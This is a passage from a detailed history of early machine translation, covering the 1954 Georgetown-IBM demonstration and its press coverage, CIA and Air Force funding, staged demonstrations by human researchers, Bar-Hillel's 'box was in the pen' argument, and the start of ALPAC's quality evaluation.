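IBM was open about the limits of the system, and most of the press printed them. Plumb gave the 250-word vocabulary in his second paragraph, and the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic brain may be near as translator* (1954) gave it directly under the headline. Even Chemical and Engineering News reported both the 250 words and the six grammar rules, although it wrongly announced above its story that Russian scientific works "are being translated to English".

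Part of the problem was the order of the release, which gave the size of the vocabulary and the remark that this was "only a scientific sample" near the end, long after "unqualified success". The Jamestown Post-Journal's *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English* (1954) reproduced nearly all of the text, so anyone who read to the end would have seen both. Chemical Week shortened the story and left out the 250-word vocabulary and the six rules, while telling readers that the importance of the event "cannot be overestimated". In March the Journal of the Franklin Institute ran almost the whole release as an article, *Electronic Translation* (1954), which presented IBM's praise for its own project as the journal's report.

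But the caveat's position cannot explain the reports that put it at the top. A more important reason is that the caveats were about size. A reader who learns that a new machine has a vocabulary of only 250 words will naturally expect the next one to have a larger one. The Los Angeles Times drew this conclusion, writing that with improvements the device could cover the dictionaries of all languages.

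The linguists had written the sentences before they placed the codes, which would have been more useful for readers to know. IBM disclosed this, but it was easy to miss in a story about the linguists trying out the rules on themselves. Plumb wrote that the scholars assembled a vocabulary and then worked out the rules, and that "several short messages" within the machine's range "were tried" at the demonstration, which sounds as if the messages came last. Newsweek was closer to the truth when it called it a tour de force for a $500,000 machine to translate "selected sentences".

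Dostert's best-known caveat raised expectations. He called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, meaning that the work was at a very early stage. Three days later, the New York Herald Tribune editorial *Electronic Linguistics* (1954) repeated the phrase and added, "but look where the airplane has gone in fifty years!" It also gave the machine an "A" in grammar and compared its promise to Gutenberg's movable type.

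The comparison with the Wrights' aeroplane holds only if the 1954 system was an early version of the machine that would eventually translate books. The aeroplane was a prototype because it could be improved step by step, but Dostert's own team soon abandoned the 1954 coding. Even if the comparison had been sound, it would have implied a wait of decades for the results Dostert expected in five years.

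### The sceptics

The linguist Mario Pei answered the editorial within days. In *A Word on Languages*, Pei (1954) mocked the "paeans of praise" for a gadget that could translate "very, very simple sentences of half a dozen words", which was a fair description of most of the sentences in the demonstration. His main argument was weaker. He asked whether any machine would ever turn Shakespeare into the language of Molière, but the sponsors wanted translations of Soviet journals. He was also promoting a rival solution, a constructed language to be taught in every elementary school.

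The Christian Science Monitor's *A Translating Machine* (1954), an editorial published two days after Kenny's report, was more measured. Its writer pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words and wondered whether the translations might sometimes be stiff. In February, Macdonald stressed that "a vast amount of work is still needed", though he also looked forward to scientists receiving foreign technical literature as soon as it was published.

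The clearest correction came in October 1955, when Jacob Ornstein, who taught at the US Department of Agriculture's Graduate School, wrote about the demonstration for *Science*. Ornstein (1955), in *Mechanical Translation*, warned that the publicity had made the problems look largely solved, and that this "does not correspond to the reality of the situation". He thought the day was "still distant" when a machine would produce an acceptable translation of a Russian scientific book. Even so, he called the translations accurate and repeated the estimate of 100 rules for 20,000 words without questioning it. None of these sceptics had tried the system on new text, so they could say only that much work remained, as Dostert himself had said.

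Other researchers might have asked harder questions, but the demonstration took them by surprise. They raised three objections. They suspected that the 701 had merely retrieved stored sentences, which was understandable but mistaken. They also objected that the system was incomplete, which IBM had openly admitted. Their strongest objection was that Dostert had announced research through newspapers, because reporters could not check what they were told and other researchers had to wait a year for Sheridan's technical account. Hutchins notes that in 1956 Leonard Brandwood, a colleague of Booth's in London, was still complaining about how little had been published on the system.

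The press also gave readers almost nothing to compare the demonstration with. According to Hutchins, only two publications mentioned any earlier research. One, Chemical and Engineering News, described a crude test by James Perry at MIT. Perry copied the words of Russian scientific sentences onto separate slips and shuffled them, so the writer who translated each word could not see its context and tailor the translation to fit. With the words back in their original order, even scientists who knew little of the subject could reportedly make sense of the result.

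The rival groups had their own reasons for disliking the publicity, since none of them had a program to show. Their surprise was useful, though, because it showed that researchers could no longer rely on personal contact to know what others were doing. In response, William Locke and Victor Yngve at MIT published the first issue of a journal, Mechanical Translation, in March 1954.

### The money

Hutchins thinks that attracting funds was probably a much more important aim for Dostert than anything the experiment might prove, and that the demonstration achieved this aim. He describes money from the CIA as the "immediate result". It came through the National Science Foundation, and Dostert was a good friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Citing a memoir by Dostert's former assistant Muriel Vasconcellos, Hutchins gives figures of about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million.

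ALPAC printed a list of the grants, which allows a check:

| Source of Georgetown's money | Dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's own funds | June 1956 to June 1958 | $106,600 |
| CIA, through the NSF | June 1956 to June 1958 | $305,000 |
| CIA, directly | June 1958 to March 1963 | $1,314,869 |
| Total | | $1,726,469 |

The first two lines add up to $411,600, which matches Hutchins's $400,000. The direct payments are up to $185,000 less than his "nearly $1.5 million", a modest gap for a figure from a memoir. (A note in ALPAC's list gives the CIA's transfers through the NSF as $205,000, but the three grants add up to $305,000.)

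The dates fit less well. The first grant to Georgetown on ALPAC's list is dated 29 June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The earliest NSF grant on the list was $18,700 to MIT in October 1954. "Immediate" is too strong unless Georgetown had earlier funding that ALPAC did not list.

Spending then grew quickly. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, increased its funding from $400,000 in fiscal year 1956 to $1.5 million in 1959, when Dostert's five-year forecast expired. Its spending peaked at just over $2 million in 1964, the year ALPAC first met. The National Academy of Sciences gives a total of $19,806,696 for all agencies up to 1965. This leaves out at least $325,000 that the CIA had passed through the NSF, which brings the total to slightly over $20 million. Neither total includes the cost of running the Air Force's own translation service, and each sponsor decided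 what counted as research on machine translation.

It is uncertain how much of this the demonstration caused. The grants that ALPAC lists for Georgetown come to less than a tenth of the total. The Defense Department had offered support as early as 1952, the need for Russian translation was real, and the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 made that need look more urgent. But the timing suggests that the demonstration mattered. Yngve's group at MIT started work in 1954, Soviet researchers began late that year, and groups in Seattle, Los Angeles, London, Cambridge and Milan followed in 1955. Hutchins (1994), in *The Georgetown-IBM Demonstration, 7th January 1954*, had no doubt that the demonstration encouraged US agencies to pay for research on a large scale.

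The demonstration arguably did what the engineers at the 1952 conference had wanted from a pilot machine. It persuaded potential sponsors that machine translation was possible, and a funded field grew up within a few years. Some of that funding paid for the serious study of Russian grammar that the 1954 program had done without.

The publicity also shaped the field's goals. Hutchins criticises the sponsors for accepting optimistic predictions "far too uncritically", and he thinks the demonstration left many researchers assuming that their main goal should be high-quality automatic translation. They dismissed as unimportant aids for human translators, such as better dictionaries, which would have been useful much sooner.

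## Chosen texts, refused tests and hidden editing, 1956 to 1964

By 1960 eleven American groups were working on machine translation with federal money, and several had programs to show. These programs translated passages from real books and articles, an advance on translating sentences the staff had written themselves. But presenters could still choose the passage, refuse to run a different one, or have someone correct the output before showing it.

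### The Soviet trials

The 1954 demonstration also started research in Moscow. According to Hutchins, the Soviet computer scientist Dimitrij Panov visited IBM in New York early that year and apparently saw the program run. His October survey of machine translation led the KGB to support research at a computing institute where he had become deputy director. The institute ran its first trials about a year later on the BESM, a large new Soviet computer. By 1956 the group could demonstrate English-to-Russian translation with a dictionary of 952 English words and 1,073 Russian ones.

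The Moscow dictionary was still tiny, but it recorded grammatical facts, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb, and the rules referred to those facts. Garvin's flags had instead specified what the program should do next with a particular word.

The rules for "much" and "many" are a series of yes-or-no questions. The program first checks whether the preceding word is "how", which gives "skolko", and then whether it is "as", which gives "stolko". If it finds neither and is translating "many", it looks for a preposition before the word and a noun after it. "In many languages" has both, so the program chooses the adjective "mnogiy". Otherwise it chooses "mnogo". A linguist who added a new noun to the dictionary only had to label it as a noun for this rule to work. At Georgetown, a linguist would have had to find a flag for the new word that did not break the sentences that already worked.

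Hutchins concludes that the Soviet group could easily extend its system to new subjects, and the group even tried literature. The system was therefore a prototype, although it would have looked much like the 1954 program to an audience.

However, a design that can grow is not evidence of good translation. In *Introductory speech*, given at a conference in Paris in June 1959, Panov (1960) mentioned that the group's chief linguist, Izabella Belskaya, had results on "a number of genuine texts". He did not say who had chosen the texts or whether she had used them to write her rules. *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), by the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, records that Soviet publications mentioned very few experiments with computers. A CIA witness blamed a shortage of computer time.

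Panov also called the 1954 experiment "revolutionary" because, in his view, it had shown that translation without any editing was possible in principle. But the translations needed no editing because Garvin had fitted the codes to the test sentences, so the experiment gave no reason to think that ordinary text could be translated without editing.

### IBM's translator and the World's Fair

The US Air Force put more than half of its listed contract money into an IBM machine built around a glass disc invented by the scientist Gilbert King. The disc was ten inches across and held 550,000 Russian and English words in binary code. The machine looked up about 30 words a second. King's group had developed a way to translate phrase by phrase and was working on using clues from the whole sentence.

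The Soviet newspaper Izvestia mocked the first version, the Mark I, on 14 August 1960. It reported that the Americans had a new translation of *War and Peace*, though only of a few fragments that fitted on one typed page. The machine's promoters responded by running the article through the Mark I and publishing the full output with the Russian text.

This was a much fairer test than the 1954 sentences, since a hostile journalist had written the text. The output was poor, opening with "Begin one should from that that in United States appeared new translation". The promoters then printed a second translation, from an improved system, which opened with "One should begin with the fact that in United States appeared new translation".

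They credited the improvement to a new ability to analyse sentences. That may explain the change in the opening, but not in the ending. The article closed with a rude Russian exclamation that the journalist dared the machine to understand. The first translation renders it as "Mowing, bite!" and the second as "Go to the devil!" Grammatical analysis cannot turn one into the other. Someone had almost certainly read the article and added the phrase to the dictionary, so the second version did not show how well the system would translate the next day's Izvestia. Readers could work this out only because they had both versions.

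In 1964 IBM showed a later model at the New York World's Fair. It had a dictionary of 150,000 words and checked up to four words on either side of each Russian word for clues to its translation. The machine could translate two typical sentences, about 240 characters, in under two seconds. The line to the printer carried only 16 characters a second, so visitors waited another 15 seconds for the English.

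A sample page of this system's output survives. The Russian text is about machine translation and refers to the page it is printed on, so someone must have written it for the sample. The English is easy to follow, as in "many linguistic questions of machine translation still are not solved". A Russian author made nearly the same remark about space biology in an article that the Air Force's IBM machine translated at about this time. The National Academy of Sciences printed the output, which includes the phrase "in given region still very many unsolved questions". "Region" should be "field", and the program did not supply the verb that Russian leaves out.

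The two machines may not have run identical programs, but the choice of text probably explains much of the difference. The people who wrote the sample page knew what it was for, whereas the biologist was writing for other biologists.

IBM's choice of a favourable text was ordinary selection, and the company showed what the machine did with it, mistakes included. The sample includes the admission that the translation "is not perfect due to unsolved problems of grammar", and it has "contents/allowance" where the program could not choose between two meanings.

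### What Congress heard in 1960

The House Committee on Science and Astronautics held four days of hearings on machine translation in May 1960. Most witnesses were more cautious than the publicity of 1954 had been. The majority thought it very difficult to predict when an operational system would arrive, and the only optimistic estimate was some time in 1961. The Air Force expected to have a machine for reading Russian print, the disc translator and an English printer working together by that autumn. The National Science Foundation saw "a strong possibility" of complete automation one day, but said much more research was needed to find out whether it was possible.

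Yngve disliked giving accuracy as a percentage, because some errors matter far more than others. He did say that researchers could not realistically reach 50 per cent at the time. He added that even 95 per cent might mean getting the familiar material right and missing the 5 per cent that was new.

The boldest promises were about speed. The CIA's witness said that a human translator averaged at most 2,600 words a day, while a computer could produce 3,000 to 50,000 an hour. Even with post-editing, he thought, people and machines together "would appreciably outproduce the human translator working alone". The National Science Foundation had seen no convincing evidence of this. It wanted someone to measure the quality of the machine output and the human effort needed to make it usable, both of which the CIA's forecast depended on.

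The witnesses also disagreed about whether post-edited output counted as machine translation. General William Ely, speaking for the Army, defined machine translation as the accurate transfer of 90 to 95 per cent of ideas, counted by whole sentences, with no editing before or after. He called anything that needed post-editing "machine aided translation". Dostert objected that every translation staff he had known revised its work, so it was unfair to call machine output trivial because it needed revision too. This is a reasonable defence of post-editing, but it does not show how much of the work the machine did. Robert Samson of the Air Force said that readers could do the post-editing themselves, and that editing for smoothness was "somewhat of a luxury".

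Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who later served on ALPAC, warned the committee that researchers could already produce "beautiful, smooth-looking translations" by unsafe methods. One was to store a single English equivalent for each Russian word. The program then never has to choose between meanings, and the output reads well but contains unpredictable errors. Readers assume that smooth English is right. Another method was to have bilingual experts edit the output before readers saw it. Oettinger thought those experts might be better employed translating "in the old-fashioned way".

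Dostert asked the committee to test Georgetown's system by having it translate a randomly selected text, which a qualified chemist would then evaluate. This would have answered the main objection to his 1954 demonstration, although one text and one judge could not establish how often the system succeeded. The committee included the test in its report, but still concluded that there were "insufficient data available" to say what post-edited machine translation was worth. It recommended a limited production service at Georgetown to find out, and called continued research "a must".

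### Lukjanow's demonstrations

Ariadne Lukjanow had led one of four groups that Dostert set to compete at Georgetown. Her method gave each dictionary entry codes for its grammatical functions, and the program matched these codes against those of other words in the sentence. Georgetown eventually adopted a rival method, and Lukjanow left and founded her own company.

At the end of June 1961 the company showed the press a program that translated an article from the Soviet newspaper Pravda into English at 60,000 words an hour, and part of it into German. Computers and Automation printed the company's announcement as *Russian Language Translated at 60,000 Words Per Hour* (1961). Lukjanow said that the test model contained only half the linguistic rules but already gave "a highly acceptable translation". She said that the other half were ready and that a full production system would follow within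 twelve months, translating 150,000 words an hour on one IBM computer and perhaps a million on a newer one. She hoped to distribute Pravda in English on the day it came out in Russian.

To show the need for this, she cited a congressional report for the claim that critical intelligence alone would require translating 250 million words a month. The same figure appears in the House committee's report, which summarizes a survey made for IBM, which sold computers. The survey put the intelligence agencies' actual requirements for Russian at 170 million words for 1960. The 250 million figure also covered China and the rest of the Soviet bloc, but it comes to 3 billion words a year, nearly 18 times the requirement for Russian.

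The size of the dictionary was a better guide to the program's quality than speed was, since a computer can print a bad translation as fast as a good one. The dictionary held just over 5,000 Russian words with 32,000 English meanings, an average of about six per word. An article on an unfamiliar subject would probably contain words that were missing, and the program would have to choose among meanings for the others. A smooth translation of an unseen article would therefore have been remarkable. It would have been much easier to produce if the staff had entered the article's vocabulary and chosen the meanings beforehand.

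In September the group demonstrated the system again, this time to an audience that included other researchers, at an international conference on machine translation at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England. The program produced excellent translations from Pravda. When people tried to test it on other Russian texts, the demonstrators refused every time.

Hutchins concludes that "there had clearly been deception". He cites recollections by Andrew Booth and by Winfred Lehmann of the University of Texas, who had both led competing translation projects. Both accounts appeared in 2000, nearly forty years after the event. Hutchins reports no explanation from Lukjanow's side.

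The refusal is damaging because Lukjanow had claimed a general system that was a year from production. If that was true, translating a new paragraph of Pravda would have been the easiest way to support the claim. The refusal would not prove deception on its own, since someone had to type a new text in a form the computer could read, and a dictionary of 5,000 words would leave gaps in the translation. But presenters can explain such problems and run a short passage anyway, and researchers were used to gaps from Georgetown's and IBM's output.

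Presenters who choose a good example are being selective, and an audience that knows this can allow for it. Presenting output prepared for one text as the work of a general program is deception. Hutchins thinks Lukjanow's demonstration was "perhaps the only clear case" of this among those linked to Georgetown researchers, and he is certain that the university's own group had not approved it.

He describes a milder practice as fairly common, in which vendors write grammar and vocabulary rules for a particular demonstration text. They can often say truthfully that the delivered product will include those rules, but the customer still learns little about how it will handle other texts. Because Georgetown had used prepared sentences in 1954, people later often suspected its researchers of adjusting their systems for demonstrations.

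### Post-editing at Georgetown and the Air Force

In 1962 Georgetown tried to produce translations that people could use. The National Academy of Sciences reports that, after eight years of work, the project "had to resort to postediting". The post-edited translations cost more than ordinary human ones and took slightly longer to produce. The CIA, which was paying for the project, had predicted the opposite two years earlier.

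Georgetown was open about how much correction its output needed. In *Machine Translation and Automatic Language Data Processing*, Dostert (1963) printed a translated chapter of a popular Russian book on cybernetics in two columns, with the raw output on the left and an edited version on the right. He told readers that the output came from a second run, made after his staff had studied a first output and improved the program.

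The columns show what an editor could add. Where the raw output has "in by friend a tongue", the edited version has "in another tongue". The program had confused the Russian words for "friend" and "other", which can take the same form. Anyone who saw only the edited text in the right-hand column would have credited the program with the editor's choice.

Dostert believed the translation conveyed information reliably enough to meet a standard proposed by Ida Rhodes of the National Bureau of Standards. Her example of a practical translation was one that enabled a scientist to repeat an experiment and get the same results. But Dostert had chosen this chapter partly because it was not very technical. It described how translating machines work, so it could not show whether a chemist could repeat an experiment from a machine translation.

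The largest service, at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD) in Ohio, used a later version of the IBM translator and was fully operational from February 1964. Its planners had asked for at least 100,000 words of Russian a day. That summer it averaged 103,146, with the computer running about 13 hours a day.

The computer did only part of the work. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little studied the service, and the National Academy of Sciences reprinted its figures:

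| Step at FTD | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the Russian text for the computer | 11 per cent |
| Post-editing the raw output | 31 per cent |
| Recomposing the pages, with figures and equations | 40 per cent |
| Everything else, including running the computer | 18 per cent |

The last line is the remainder after subtracting the other three. The figures leave out overheads and the cost of the equipment, so they understate the machine's share. Even so, post-editing cost nearly three times as much as preparing the Russian text. Four years earlier, Samson had told Congress that readers could do the post-editing themselves.

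An average document took 109 days to go through the service, or 44 days if it had high priority. The computer processed an average of 7,569 words an hour, so a 10,000-word report needed less than an hour and a half of machine time. The delays came from post-editing, production and queues between the steps.

Nothing suggests that the Air Force concealed its editors, but the name "mechanical translation" was misleading. Anyone who heard that a machine was translating 100,000 words a day could easily assume the English came out ready to read. By the time ALPAC reported, people were increasingly calling the service "machine-aided translation". ALPAC thought this name still reversed the roles, and called the service "human-aided machine translation" because the editors were making up for the machine's deficiencies.

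## Bar-Hillel's argument that full automation was out of reach

Bar-Hillel told the 1952 conference that fully automatic translation was "practically excluded". In October and November 1958 he visited nearly all the American groups to see what they had achieved since. He recalled that in 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending $3 million a year.

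He told the Office of Naval Research, one of the sponsors, that much of this effort had the wrong goal, which *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar Hillel, 1959) called fully automatic high-quality translation. "Fully automatic" meant that nobody edits the text beforehand or the output afterwards. "High quality" meant as good as an average qualified translator's work. This standard allowed for some mistakes, since translators make them too, and he was "comparing averages only". A year later, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) declared the goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

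### Why early progress misled researchers

In the first years of machine translation research, researchers solved many problems quickly, and experts could often make sense of the rough output. Many researchers concluded that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel replied that they had solved the simplest problems first, and that the "few" left over were very hard.

Bar-Hillel used a Russian sentence of twenty words to show how counting candidate translations could exaggerate a program's progress. If seven or eight of the words have a single English equivalent and the rest have several, he estimated, there are a few tens of thousands of candidates. If a program then settles all but four words, and those four still have three equivalents each, only 81 candidates (3⁴) remain. The program has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the candidates and seems almost finished, but it has settled only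 eight or nine of the twelve or thirteen words that needed a decision, and probably the easiest ones.

Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", the mistake of expecting the last 20 per cent of a job to take a quarter of the effort of the first 80 per cent, when it may take many times as much. He added, without measurements to support it, that a few per cent would remain beyond "every conceivable effort".

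Bar-Hillel was also sceptical of Lukjanow's claim of high-quality automatic translation, two years before she showed her system to the press. He saw only two ways to test it. Outsiders could choose a large and varied body of text and compare the output with a qualified translator's, or she could publish the whole program. Her group had done neither. He had heard about a demonstration in which the staff had prepared the vocabulary and sentence structures of most of the material in advance. When they ran a text for which they had prepared only the vocabulary, the output was far from high quality and sometimes ungrammatical.

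### The case for partly mechanised translation

Anyone who gave up on fully automatic, high-quality translation could accept lower quality or keep a human editor. Bar-Hillel thought that many groups were lowering quality in a dangerous way. Their programs would print the likeliest equivalent of each word, giving smooth text that was right perhaps "95%" of the time but gave readers few clues to where the errors were. He preferred a program that printed several equivalents, or broken grammar, wherever it could not resolve an ambiguity, so that the editor knew where to look.

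Bar-Hillel's figures left little room for machine translation to save money. Human translation from Russian cost one to three cents a word, and typing the text for the computer cost about half a cent. He doubted that editing the machine's output would soon cost less than half as much as human translation. If human translation cost two cents a word, editing and typing would together cost a cent and a half, leaving half a cent for the computer and any saving. He therefore wanted a machine that could read print, which might reduce the cost of entering the text to a twentieth of a cent a word.

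Bar-Hillel predicted that translation centres on these lines could compete with human translators after three to five years of concentrated work and a short subsidy, the same interval Dostert had given in 1954. He admitted that his belief in a winning combination was "somewhat irrational". By 1962 he was more pessimistic, and wrote in *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), published in the Times Literary Supplement, that no such combination was economically feasible yet.

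In the same article he warned that the United States or the Soviet Union would probably stage a demonstration that year, translating a whole scientific article. Newspaper readers would be unable to judge the English and would be "badly deceived". He offered them a rough calculation as protection:

| | Human translation | Raw machine output |
|---|---|---|
| Producing one page | £2 | £2 |
| Reading time for 100 scientists | 10 hours | 20 hours |
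| Cost of their time | £10 | £20 |
| Total | £12 | £22 |

Bar-Hillel's assumption that raw output took twice as long to read was generous, because one report had estimated four times as long. On his figures, even a free machine would save nothing once twenty people had read the page.

### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel's best-known argument is in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the 1960 survey (Bar-Hillel, 1960). It uses a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen", and the story ends with John happy.

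Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A translator has to choose between them, because the target language will almost certainly have a different word for each. Anyone who knows English immediately chooses the playpen. Grammar cannot explain the choice, because "pen" is a noun in the same position either way.

Nearby words do not settle the meaning of "pen" either. A program that chose the writing tool whenever "inkstand" was in the sentence would be right for "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen". Bar-Hillel thought readers decide by knowing the usual sizes of things. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. No translation program or dictionary of the time held such knowledge. Weaver had argued that enough surrounding text would settle any word's meaning, but this was true only for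 readers who already knew about the world.

A programmer could still get the sentence right with a special rule, such as reading "pen" as "playpen" whenever "box" is nearby. Bar-Hillel dismissed such fixes as arbitrary because they would fail on the next example, and this rule fails on "The pen was in the box". Garvin's flags on individual words had the same weakness.

Colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people know endlessly many things they have never stored. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. A machine would have to draw such inferences when a person would, and nobody had made a serious proposal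 for how.

The example shows that a dictionary, a grammar and rules about neighbouring words are not enough to work out the meaning of every sentence that a person can understand. That was an important result in 1960, when most groups were working on these methods. Bar-Hillel's further conclusions are less well supported.

One problem with this argument is that Bar-Hillel had, as he admitted, "no idea how often" such sentences occur. He accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none, but still concluded that if they occurred at all, a service claiming human quality would need a post-editor. Yet he had defined high quality by the average translator, who also makes mistakes. If sentences like this one were rare enough, a program could get all of them wrong and still match that average. One failure doesn't show how often a system fails, and admirers of the 1954 demonstration had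 made a similar mistake when they read too much into a few successes.

Bar-Hillel also claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could choose the right meaning. His evidence was that nobody had a workable proposal, which supports a forecast for the next few years but not for all time. The only remedy he discussed in the appendix was for people to supply the facts and the machinery for inference. (ALPAC's forecast in 1966, that no useful machine translation was in prospect, was less sweeping because it ruled nothing out for the distant future.)

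### Could a machine learn to translate?

The 1960 survey left open the possibility of machines that could learn. Bar-Hillel thought that only such machines could ever translate well consistently, but he declined to speculate about them. He took up the question at a NATO summer school in Venice in July 1962. The last lecture in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) is titled "Why machines won't learn to translate well".

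Bar-Hillel listed what a good human translator needs: command of both languages, general knowledge, expertise in the subject and intelligence. Computers had none of the last three, and he now doubted that they could master even the grammar of a language. The best-known learning program played checkers and improved with practice, but its inventor had given it the rules and a set of strategies, and it learned only to rank the strategies.

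Some researchers hoped that computers would discover the rules of grammar by "induction" from large texts. Bar-Hillel called this talk irresponsible and said induction was "nothing but a magic word" in this context. He estimated that children learn grammar from no more than a few hundred thousand utterances. He thought they could do this only because evolution had given the human brain a special structure for language, which nobody knew how to build into a computer.

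This was a fair description of the learning machines of 1962. In the lecture, Bar-Hillel limited his claim to machines "as we know them today or foresee them according to known principles", a qualification missing from the title. Eight years earlier, he had warned that people often ridicule sound innovations at first out of "mental laziness" (Bar-Hillel, 1954).

### Oettinger and Yngve

Other leading researchers were reaching similar conclusions. Oettinger (1963), in *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation*, agreed with the main points of Bar-Hillel's critique and was harsher about the publicity. He blamed "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for spreading the idea of fully automatic high-quality translation, and potential users' wishful thinking for keeping it alive.

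He thought this pressure had made one product worse. The designers of the translator built around King's photographic disc allowed only one English equivalent for most Russian words, a practice he warned Congress about in 1960. Tests by a major potential user showed the danger that Bar-Hillel had seen in smooth output. When the equivalent was wrong, readers were helpless because they could not see the alternatives. Someone then had to find the original and consult a translator, which took more time and money than doing without the machine.

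Oettinger's group at Harvard had also found far more ambiguity in grammar than anyone expected. Their program listed every structure its rules allowed for a sentence. One test sentence was about people "who apply for marriage licenses wearing shorts or pedal pushers" (calf-length trousers). The readings included licences that wear shorts, and people who sell pedals the way drug pushers sell drugs. Oettinger concluded that "the outlook is grim" for full automation.

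Yngve (1964), who had taken over Bar-Hillel's work at MIT, recalled in *Implications of Mechanical Translation Research* that researchers had first hoped to convey the meaning and had thought correct grammar and style too difficult. Now they expected to manage grammar and even some style, but were "very worried about the meaning". He called the obstacle the "semantic barrier". Speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to know, he explained, so a single word to his wife could replace several paragraphs to a stranger. He thought a machine would translate adequately only when it could "understand" the text.

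This is close to Bar-Hillel's diagnosis, but Yngve treated it as a reason for more research. He acknowledged that many people were leaving the field because the goal seemed too remote. He and others were "pressing forward undaunted", studying how sentences carry meaning and how programs might turn English into logic.

### The replies of 1971

The US Air Force later paid the University of Texas to ask some twenty specialists whether Bar-Hillel's goal was feasible. In *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Lehmann and Stachowitz (1971) concluded that "quality translation can be achieved in the near future". Garvin expected acceptable output in five to ten years with adequate funding. Three Soviet researchers, in an article the study cited, thought about five years would be enough.

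These forecasts did not answer the argument about the pen. Lehmann and Stachowitz ranked possible systems by the information they used, with knowledge of the world at the top. Their example was the German sentence "Eisenhower folgte Truman", which can mean that Eisenhower succeeded Truman or that he obeyed him. They conceded that a system with knowledge of the world was unattainable at the time, and hoped that a simpler one would satisfy scientists. The specialists could not agree on what "high quality" meant.

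Bar-Hillel took part and had softened his position. He said that he had used the phrase in too absolute a sense, and that quality depended on what the user needed. He was still unimpressed by the Georgetown system that scientists at Oak Ridge, a research centre in Tennessee, were using. Zarechnak, who ran it, rated its output about 80 per cent complete, whereas Bar-Hillel said 35 to 40 per cent. Another participant explained that Zarechnak was judging how informative the output was and Bar-Hillel how readable. In 1962 Bar-Hillel had called most research on machine translation "a wanton expenditure of research money". He now recommended further research as intellectually respectable, though he still wanted people and machines to share the work.

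The dates by which optimists had expected success passed without it. In *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, Nirenburg (1996) thought his assessment of the field would not have looked out of place around 1960. He accepted that a complete store of world knowledge was unattainable but argued that an incomplete one could still be useful. He also doubted that statistical methods, which learn from existing translations, could handle the open-endedness of language. But he noted that the best chess programs contained little knowledge of strategy and still competed with grandmasters, and he wondered whether the same would happen in translation.

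### How trained systems handle the sentence

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, translate Bar-Hillel's story about John correctly. In German, for example, they render "pen" as "Laufstall" (playpen), not "Stift" (writing pen). This is weak evidence by itself, because textbooks have discussed the example for decades and the models have almost certainly trained on the answer. But current models also choose the right meaning in newly written versions, such as one with a spring in the pen and one with a goat in it.

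In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in the model so that it gets better at predicting the next word of a vast collection of text. That text reflects a great deal about what fits inside what, and the adjusted numbers capture enough of it to favour the right meaning of "pen" without anyone entering the sizes of toy boxes and playpens. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge that is not in the sentence, but he wrongly inferred from the failure of every method he knew that no method could supply it. The method that worked was a form of the induction from large texts that he had dismissed.

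However, he was partly right about children. The models train on trillions of words, millions of times more than the few hundred thousand utterances he thought a child needed.

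## How ALPAC measured translation quality

The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been paying for machine translation research for about a decade when they set up a joint group to coordinate it. The group wanted outside advice, so in October 1963 the foundation's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee. This committee, ALPAC, first met the following April. The three agencies also paid for its inquiry, which cost $59,000.

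Besides Pierce, the chairman, the members were John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist; Alan Perlis, a computer scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology; Eric Hamp, a linguist at Chicago; David Hays of RAND; and Oettinger. Another linguist, Charles Hockett of Cornell, resigned before the committee wrote its report. Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation, but Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (1996) that they had become disillusioned with its progress. The committee heard from active machine translation researchers, including Garvin and King, but none were members.

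ALPAC defined machine translation as going "by algorithm" from computer-readable text to a useful translation, with no human translating or editing. The Air Force's post-edited service therefore did not count, and the question was whether raw output was useful. The committee found that the government had "no reliable way to measure the quality of translation" and paid Carroll to develop one.

### Carroll's experiment

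Carroll's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) compared six English versions of *Machine and Thought*, a Russian book on cybernetics. Three were human translations, one published and supposedly done with care, and two dictated quickly. The other three came from different computer programs, which he identified only by letters. He picked 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all.

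Carroll recruited 36 raters. Half were Harvard science students who had high scores for verbal ability and knew no Russian. The other half could read scientific Russian, and most were graduate students or teachers of the language. Carroll told the raters that computers had produced some of the translations, but not which ones. Each rater saw all 144 sentences, on separate pages and in random order, but only one translation of each, so that their opinion of one version could not affect their rating of another.

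The raters first scored each sentence for intelligibility, from 1 to 9. A sentence scored 9 "reads like ordinary text", one scored 5 conveys its general idea "only after considerable study", and one scored 1 is hopelessly unintelligible. To make the steps between scores roughly equal, Carroll had sorted about 200 practice sentences into nine piles that seemed evenly spaced in quality, then written a description of each pile.

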